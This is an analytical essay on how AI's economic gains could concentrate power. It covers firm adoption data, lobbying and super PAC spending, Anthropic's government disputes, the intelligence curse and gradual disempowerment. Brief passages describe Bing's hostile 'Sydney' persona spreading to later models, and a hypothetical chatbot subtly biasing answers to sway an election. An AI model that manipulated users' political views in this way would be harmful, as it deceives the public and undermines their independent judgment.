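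Ten times as much AI labour wouldn't make a company ten times as productive while some tasks still need people. In the earlier worked example, it raised output by about 80%. But a single company can partly escape this limit by hiring people away from its competitors. An insurer with a large AI workforce could take slower rivals' staff as well as their customers, but it would have to offer the staff higher pay. Hadshar accepts that human labour, especially manual work, might become more valuable before it becomes less so.

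### Which firms use AI

Large American firms use AI more than small ones. The figures below are averages of six rounds of a US Census Bureau survey, up to early October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated them from the published data.

| Employees | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
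| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

From December to May, AI use rose only among firms with at least 20 employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In May, under 20% of firms with one to four employees used AI.

Other sources give much higher figures. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, but *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) makes clear that this number comes from customers of the payments company Ramp. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, that 69% of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

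Most firms that use AI use it in only a few parts of the business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 57% of American firms that use AI have it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that 11% of the large companies in the S&P 500 share index had built AI deeply into their processes in 2025, and two-thirds of those were technology companies.

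A firm's size also matters less once it has started using AI. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's own records to study the business version of ChatGPT. Listed American companies that bought it had median revenue of $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for those that didn't. Among the buyers, however, larger companies used it less per employee.

### What users have gained so far

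The best evidence that AI helps large firms more comes from Europe. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) estimate that adopting AI raises labour productivity by 4%, with the gains concentrated in medium and large firms. They find no job losses at these firms. Firms needed to invest in software, data or training to get the full benefit.

Four per cent is useful to a business but far below Hadshar's tenfold growth. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years. They expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three, with larger gains at larger firms. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. Large and small firms gave similar answers.

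Firms that use AI widely tend to perform better, as *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds, but successful firms may be more likely to adopt it. Chatterji and colleagues found that companies that had invested more in research and organisation by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, were more likely to buy it later. Comparing users and non-users today therefore partly measures advantages the users already had.

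The evidence that AI benefits firms is stronger for those that build their own systems than for those that buy them. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviews 44 studies of AI in firms. In one of them, firms that built their own AI were still more productive after the researchers controlled for differences between firms, but firms that bought it were not. Castellacci points out that a standard product gives no firm an edge if all its competitors can buy it too.

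A product that anyone can buy can still give a firm an advantage if the firm has something to combine it with. Castellacci describes how the consultancy KPMG gave an AI assistant from the software company SAP access to 200,000 pages of KPMG's records of moving clients to new software. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants said they saved about 90 minutes a day. Competitors can buy the same assistant but not KPMG's archive. Such complementary assets often let imitators profit more than inventors.

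There is less evidence on market share. In work covered by Castellacci's review, Babina and colleagues found that the growth that came with AI investment was concentrated among larger firms. That research mostly concerns older forms of AI, which required a company to hire specialists. A small firm can now subscribe to a leading model.

### Small firms and beginners

Some evidence favours small firms. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) estimates that each additional AI device a small manufacturer develops is associated with about 3% higher labour productivity, a result that holds under all the paper's methods. The estimate for large manufacturers is higher, at about 4%, but disappears under one of the methods. This shows that small firms can benefit, but not that they benefit more than large ones. The paper covers companies that sell products containing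 AI, not companies that use AI in their offices.

The need to reorganise around AI may give new firms an opening. The S&P 500 study finds that profits follow a J-curve, falling before they rise as companies move towards deep use of AI. It finds no difference in productivity. A big insurer has to retrain staff and rebuild old systems, while a new one can design its work around AI from the start. But the new firm lacks the older insurer's customers and records, so it has to win business before the older insurer finishes reorganising.

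Knowledge of how to use AI also spreads between firms. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) argues that AI specialists from companies with few layers of management, where staff experiment a lot, bring productivity gains to their next employer. An early user can therefore lose its advantage when its staff leave, just as an AI developer can.

The effects on less skilled workers are mixed. An AI trained on experts' conversations can pass their methods on to a beginner, who can then do more difficult work. But the company owns the system and may need fewer experts, or fewer beginners. Early-career staff are the heaviest users of ChatGPT at work, sending eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at their firm. Their employment has also fallen furthest behind in the occupations most exposed to AI, so heavy use doesn't mean they receive the gains.

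### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson of Forethought asks in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. He calls his conclusions speculative.

His main argument concerns superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can spend its output on more workers, who produce more output, which buys still more workers. In Davidson's simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, *Y*, so that

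Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is its size at the start, *t* is the number of years and *k* is a constant. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60 and the rest of the world with 40, and that *k* is 0.001. The leader then begins by growing at 6% a year and the others at 4%.

| Year | Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
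| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

If both grew at the same steady rate, the leader's share would stay at 60%. The formula can't hold for long, because the leader's output would become infinite before year 17. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments about such growth and finds it plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but too uncertain for high confidence. Regulation and physical shortages could prevent it.

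The example also assumes that the leader starts with more than half of world output, but no country has that much, and the United States produces only about a quarter. If it cut itself off, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a ratio of 1:3 to 8:3, it would make up 73% of the total. America and its allies together already produce more than half.

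No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on equipment and skills in many countries, so a leading country that suddenly stopped trading would lose a lot of output. Davidson thinks it might accept this loss, or stop trading gradually, if growth was fast enough to make up the loss within weeks or months.

### What could happen before full automation

The self-reinforcing growth in Davidson's argument requires full automation of both physical and mental work. Until then, the tasks that still need people will slow that growth.

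Other effects described in the argument could begin before full automation. A country could raise its share of world output by adopting AI faster than others. A separate simulation by RAND suggests that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, enough to make an economy about twice as large after 20 years as it would otherwise be. However, this estimate is for a scenario in which AI approaches general human ability. Governments can also restrict exports, as the United States and its allies already do with AI chips.

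Davidson is most convinced by the objection that technology spreads. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. To stop this, a government would have to prevent its own companies from making profitable sales abroad, which would lower the country's output at first.

His example of trade fits the transition period well because it still includes human workers. Workers in German factories build new machines using instructions from American AI systems. A single AI developer could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gain, but if several developers compete, the German companies could keep most of it. Either way, the new machines would be in Germany. As AI makes factories, materials and manual work more valuable, other countries gain bargaining power.

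A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks and spying would largely stop once AI did all the sensitive research, because no humans would know the secrets. The commenter argued that even a small country could then outgrow the rest if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This argument also depends on AI replacing human researchers, which hasn't happened yet.

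Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though he finds the idea surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It would then have to acquire more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion, it could do this in nine months only if its factories and robots doubled every month. He first estimated a doubling time of about a year after AI matched human abilities, but later thought faster growth more plausible. A company couldn't grow this fast while its factories still depended on human workers, whose numbers can't double in a month.

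### Users' gains and developers' power

When users do well, AI developers usually have less economic power. KPMG benefits from its archive whichever model it uses, and can ask several suppliers to compete for its business. Customers would also have more bargaining power if their industries became more concentrated. A developer that sells equally to 100 insurers loses 1% of its insurance revenue if one leaves, but would lose 20% if there were only five.

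Gains to early users of AI don't spread power widely, because the firms with the most data and money to invest are often already large. Some of them, such as Google, also develop AI.

Centralisation could also make users more dependent on developers. A retailer that replaces its local managers with an AI system may have no one left who can run its stores without it. Large users therefore limit developers' power mainly while several good models are available and switching between them is easy, as was broadly the case in late 2026.

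A leading country's interests can also conflict with those of its developers. If a government stopped them from selling their best models abroad, it might compensate them with government contracts, but they would then depend more on a single customer that also regulates them.

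## How economic gains become political influence, and what limits it

A company that gets rich from AI can gain political influence by paying for lobbying and election campaigns, becoming a supplier the government can't easily replace, or shaping the information and advice people receive. If AI profits replaced wages as the main source of tax revenue, officials might have less reason to care what workers want. But getting rich doesn't guarantee influence, because governments can give companies orders, voters can punish politicians who side with them, and rival companies often want opposite things.

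### Lobbying

Lobbyists try to persuade lawmakers and officials, and sometimes hand them a draft of the law their client wants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

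Anthropic, Google and Microsoft spend little on lobbying relative to their size. Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian report based on the Financial Times. That was about two cents for every $100 of its revenue. Google spent around $6.5 million and Microsoft around $5 million, roughly what they had spent in earlier years. Any of these companies could afford to spend a hundred times as much, which suggests that money alone is not enough to get favourable laws.

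Expertise may matter more, because a company that understands the technology can offer to write the rules. In autumn 2026, Anthropic circulated a confidential AI bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have required no licence for companies that test models for safety, and would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

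The backlash began only after the leak. Opponents can't object to a draft they haven't seen, so the attempts that become public probably make lobbying look less successful than it is. The bill was also partly defensible, because it would have required the government to convince a court before shutting down a company's product, rather than letting it act on an official's word.

### Campaign money

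A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

Most of the money came from two networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a linked nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

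Sledge traces the strategy to Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. The strategy is to build up a large fund, spend it against candidates who oppose the industry, and support friendly ones in both parties. It relies partly on fear. If a well-funded campaign ends one politician's career, others may keep quiet about the industry without it having to spend anything on them.

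The first big test was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but his defeat did not give Leading the Future an ally. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

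The networks then became much more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. They spent the most on supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent used the support against her, calling her "Data Center Darline".

| Race | Candidate | Main AI network in support | Spending | Result |
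|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, South Carolina | Graham (Republican) | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Senate, Nebraska | Ricketts (Republican) | Public First | $0.3 million | Won |
| House, Florida 25th | Moskowitz (Democrat) | Leading the Future | $0.3 million | Won |
| House, Florida 25th | Singer (Republican) | Public First | $0.9 million | Lost |
| House, Montana 1st | Flint (Republican) | Leading the Future | $0.6 million | Lost |

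All three losers in the table were Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, so they might have lost with or without AI money. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

Election results are also an incomplete measure of influence. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where it couldn't change the result but could earn a future lawmaker's goodwill. The results also don't show when a politician drops a bill for fear of being targeted as Bores was. The spending totals are incomplete too, because they leave out nonprofits that can spend on politics without naming their donors, as Rouhandeh (2026) points out in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*.

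### Governments and their AI suppliers

A government that uses one company's models to run its tax office or plan military operations may find it hard to refuse that company's requests. Replacing the models could take years, and officials may need the company's help to understand them. CNAS's warning about companies that become too big to fail applies here. The company could ask for weaker regulation, or officials might weaken it without being asked.

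In the clearest case so far, economic success did not give an AI firm power over the government. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Department of Defense labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". A supplier that the department couldn't do without would have been better able to insist on its terms. Because several companies were selling models of similar quality, the government could risk a dispute with one of them.

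The government's dependence on AI firms could still grow through technical standards. After a later dispute with the government, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Such a scale could be useful to officials, but if regulators adopted it, the companies would have helped write the test for their own products.

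### The June 2026 withdrawal

That later dispute began on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) explains that the company shut the models down for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

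The government said that hostile users might jailbreak the models. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm describes the order as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, also discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

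In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Full access returned on July 1, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. The company also promised to let federal reviewers test its frontier models before release.

Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, but one government department could still take its best products off the market with a letter. The company's wealth also gave officials leverage over it, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Bove notes, an open conflict with the government could have spoiled the sale.

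Cody argues that the ban on Anthropic's models was hard to sustain because rivals offered similar capabilities, so it did little for security. But customers could also move to those rivals, which made the ban more expensive for Anthropic. A developer with no close rivals would lose fewer customers during a ban, and the government would find it harder to manage without its models. A long technical lead would therefore strengthen a developer against both the state and its competitors.

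The ban did Anthropic little lasting financial harm. Less than five months after the ban ended, the company had a stock market value of $1.5 trillion. Governments can evidently control what a developer sells without limiting how rich its owners become.

### Control by a few officials

State control may move power from company executives to an equally small group of officials. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Frazier explains in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that under the framework a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and give the government early access. Lawfare reports that the final order cut the access period from 90 days to 30 and kept a disclaimer that it created no licensing system. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order.

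The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls turned the voluntary framework into a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion and noted that OpenAI seemed to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Other companies had seen Anthropic lose its best models overnight, so they had good reason to agree to almost anything the government called voluntary.

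According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the government still hadn't published the framework by October. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether developers could share those models with other governments, so they couldn't tell whether officials treated companies equally. An official could favour a company that gave money to the right campaign, or punish one that refused to help monitor the government's critics. The Pentagon dispute makes the second danger fairly concrete, because Anthropic insisted on surveillance limits that also restricted the state.

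Public control would spread power more widely if Congress wrote the rules, the government published them and companies could appeal to a court. It would also help if the office that tests models weren't the one that buys or bans them. These safeguards would slow decisions, which is a drawback if a model is dangerous. An emergency order that expired after a few weeks unless a judge renewed it would partly solve this problem.

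### Information and advice

More than a billion people use chatbots, and some ask them about laws, news and candidates. The developer trains the model and writes its standing instructions, so it could make the answers favour its own interests, and few users would notice a small bias.

A small bias could still decide an election. Graham lost in South Carolina by 4.4 percentage points, so she would have tied if 2.2% of voters had switched to her. If half the voters had used the same chatbot, it would have had to change the votes of about 4.4% of its users. A chatbot might not be able to do this without anyone noticing.

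Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect people to get more and more of their news, analysis and companionship from AI. They point to tobacco companies, which spent decades using their money to influence government policy and public attitudes. They also cite an accident in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. People wrote about Sydney so much that it entered the training data of later models, and a little prompting could make some models from other companies behave the same way. The episode suggests that chatbots can spread ideas widely, but that developers don't fully control which ones.

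Competition offers some protection against biased chatbots, because users can put the same question to another company's model. It protects them less when all the developers want the same thing, such as lower taxes on AI companies, because their chatbots might all be biased in the same direction.

So far, developers don't seem to have won people over to AI. Rouhandeh cites a CNN poll from September in which more than 75% of Americans had fears or concerns about AI's growth. The companies either haven't tried to change opinion through their chatbots or haven't succeeded.

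### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could make governments and companies lose interest in ordinary people. They think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money, as taxpayers, workers and customers, and because people can remove those in power, by voting or by a credible threat of revolt.

One reason governments build schools, roads and courts is that educated people in a working economy earn more and pay more tax. Companies pay well and offer perks for a similar reason. If AI did all the work, this spending would bring no return. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents always want human teachers, nobody in power would have a financial reason to pay for the school.

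Tax would then come mainly from AI companies and the businesses that use AI. Drago and Laine compare this with rentier states, which live on payments for oil or minerals instead of taxes on their citizens. They suggest watching where government revenue comes from. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. The curse would be taking hold if corporate taxes in rich countries grew to a share of revenue like oil's in Norway or Saudi Arabia.

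The United States is still far from that point. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports that taxes on employment made up just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024, and 46% of Britain's. At their third-quarter rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year, or a third of 1% of US GDP. Both made operating losses that quarter, so a tax on profits would have raised little from them and much more from Nvidia.

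During the transition, the loss of wage income might even make governments more concerned about workers. Dorrell cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that American taxes add about 25% to the cost of labour but only 5% to the cost of software and equipment. If a company replaces $100 of wages with $100 of software, the government's revenue falls from about $25 to $5. The government then has a reason to keep people in work, or at least to tax AI more heavily. Officials can neglect workers without losing revenue only once they've found a way to collect the money from AI companies, which will probably resist.

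Schools will also keep paying for themselves while some tasks need people. In the earlier hospital example, AI made a surgeon's time more valuable, so training another surgeon became a better investment. But a government might spend heavily on people who can do the remaining tasks and neglect those whose skills AI has replaced.

The second reason for looking after people lasts as long as they can vote in fair elections. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. During the transition, their argument is therefore most worrying for countries without democracy and for countries with no large AI companies to tax, which could lose wage income while the profits go to American companies.

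### How well the oil comparison holds

Oil states with similar revenues have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each country had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, and most people there remained very poor.

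Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. Where an uprising seemed likely, rulers provided public services to win support. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of an uprising would sway a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones. But while police and soldiers are still human, they can refuse orders, so a ruler can't ignore the threat.

Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo each get roughly a third of their state revenue from natural resources. Norway has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per person, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The share of revenue that comes from resources can't explain this difference on its own.

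Drago and Laine attribute the difference to institutions, because Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, provides better evidence. Most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, provided they are still healthy when the wealth from AI arrives.

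AI also differs from oil in two ways that make it a less convenient source of income for a government that wants to ignore its citizens. An oil state usually sells abroad, so it doesn't need its own people as customers, while AI developers sell largely to businesses whose customers live on wages. AI companies can also shift their profits to another country, while an oil field stays where it is. On the other hand, oil runs out, which has pushed some governments to develop other industries and the people to work in them, and governments don't have that reason with AI.

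### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument that doesn't require anyone to plan anything. They say the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well because people control them in two ways. People exert some control deliberately, such as by voting and boycotting, and have some because companies and governments can't work without their labour, taxes and obedience.

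As AI replaces people, the second kind of control weakens, and then so does the first. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't. States face similar pressure from rival states. AI companies use their profits to influence laws in ways that help them grow, which gives them more money to spend on influence.

The government could try to correct this by taxing AI and giving everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the government for their living while contributing little to it. On this view, redistribution would solve poverty but worsen the problem of power, because the government would gain economic leverage over its voters.

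Drago and Laine mainly worry that a few people will control AI and ignore everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners might lose control too, as AI systems make decisions too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to follow. If they're right, developers' influence could be temporary, because an executive who must accept the AI's advice to keep up with competitors doesn't have much power.

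Much of this requires AI that can replace people almost everywhere. A milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, could begin earlier. People would live comfortably and still vote, but politicians would rely on AI to draft and explain laws, and protests would achieve less. Labour's share of American income is at a record low, which is consistent with workers gradually losing economic importance, but most of the decline came before chatbots.

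*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the argument for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. Society could interrupt it, for example with laws, strikes or local bans on construction. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop the process, but think they might fail because each part of society puts pressure on the others. The events of 2026 show that people can notice early and organise. It's less clear that they will organise against the changes that matter most, because a building next door is much easier to oppose than a slow loss of bargaining power.

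### Voters, workers, rivals and courts

In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stan reports. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) writes that anger about data centres also helped Democrats win control of Congress. The change in control could affect policy, because Democrats in Congress are more sceptical of data centres than Republicans. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (enthusiast), Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97.

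The votes were a clear defeat for a wealthy industry, but local bans are a blunt way to limit its power. A company can build in the next county or abroad. If enough places refuse, computing power becomes scarcer and companies that already have data centres can charge more for it, which would hurt newcomers most. The bans also don't affect what developers do with the computing power they already have.

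Two groups of workers were able to win more specific protections because their employers still needed them. Dorrell describes how Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and got limits on the use of AI in scripts. American dockworkers later demanded a total ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries. They didn't get the ban, but they did secure protection against fully automated equipment.

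Developers' employees can object too, as they have in debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI about unreleased models. A company whose researchers might leave for a rival has to take their objections seriously. This limit may weaken sooner than most, because developers are automating their own research first.

Rival companies often cancel out some of each other's influence. In Florida, Leading the Future and Public First backed opposing candidates. In July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models, and most of the AI industry supported it, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic, which Masnick criticises harshly, didn't sign. The companies' positions follow their business interests fairly closely. Nvidia gains when anyone can run a model on its chips, while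 Anthropic competes with models that people can download for free, though it also gives safety reasons for its caution.

Rivalry between AI companies protects the public only on questions where the companies disagree. When companies with opposite views on safety both stand to gain from a policy, their lobbying efforts reinforce each other. For example, Leading the Future wants federal rules to override state laws, and Anthropic's leaked bill would have overridden some of those laws.

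Courts and competition authorities can compel companies to hand over documents, change contracts or sell parts of their business. POGO reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, sent civil subpoenas in the autumn. But cases take years, and models change every few months. By contrast, the Commerce Department got Anthropic to agree to new safeguards in 19 days, without a trial.

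### What the main remedies would change

Competition law can reduce developers' profits and shorten their lead. Regulators could block mergers, stop a developer from cutting off companies that compete with it, and enforce the portability rules discussed earlier. Developers would then have less to spend on politics, and governments would have more suppliers to choose from. But most of the income developers lost would go to their customers, many of which are large companies, so competition law would do little to move income from owners back to workers.

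Taxes on capital deal with that more directly. Amodei told CNN in 2025 that a special tax on AI companies might be necessary, although it would be against his own interests. Bill Gates has proposed taxing robots that replace workers, but tax officials would struggle to decide what counts as a robot. Raising the tax rate on software and equipment closer to the rate on labour would avoid this difficulty and remove a reason to automate work that people do just as well.

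The cost depends on how investors respond. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund modelled a 15% tax on capital income in Britain. In their model, many households ended up better off, but households as a whole lost more than twice as much income as the tax raised. The tax would also make the state more dependent on profits, which Drago and Laine fear. A broad tax on all capital would be safer in this respect than one on a few AI companies, because no single taxpayer could threaten the budget by leaving.

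Wider ownership would give people an income from AI that doesn't depend on a yearly decision by the government. A public fund could buy shares for every citizen, as Norway's does with its oil money. The amounts would be small at first. If an American fund had owned 10% of Anthropic when its valuation reached $1.5 trillion, the stake would have been worth about $440 per person. At a 4% return, each person would have received less than $18 a year. A useful fund would need to own a large part of the whole economy and buy its shares before most of the rise in value.

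Owning shares also doesn't bring control, as Anthropic's special voting share shows. If companies gave a public fund real voting power, the fund's managers would have influence over the country's most important companies, so citizens would need a way to appoint and remove them. Paying dividends directly to individuals would at least keep politicians from controlling the income.

Public access to compute could directly reduce the leading firms' advantage, because universities, small companies and public agencies could train their own models, run open-weight ones and check developers' claims. It would help most with the government's independence, since officials with their own chips and engineers wouldn't have to rely on a supplier to tell them what its model can do.

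Public computing on the scale of a leading AI firm would cost nearly $20 billion a year, based on Anthropic's rate of spending on research computing in early 2026. Running and testing existing models would cost far less. If a minister decided who could use the public computers, critics of the government might face long delays. An independent body with published rules, like the ones that award research grants in many countries, would be a better choice.
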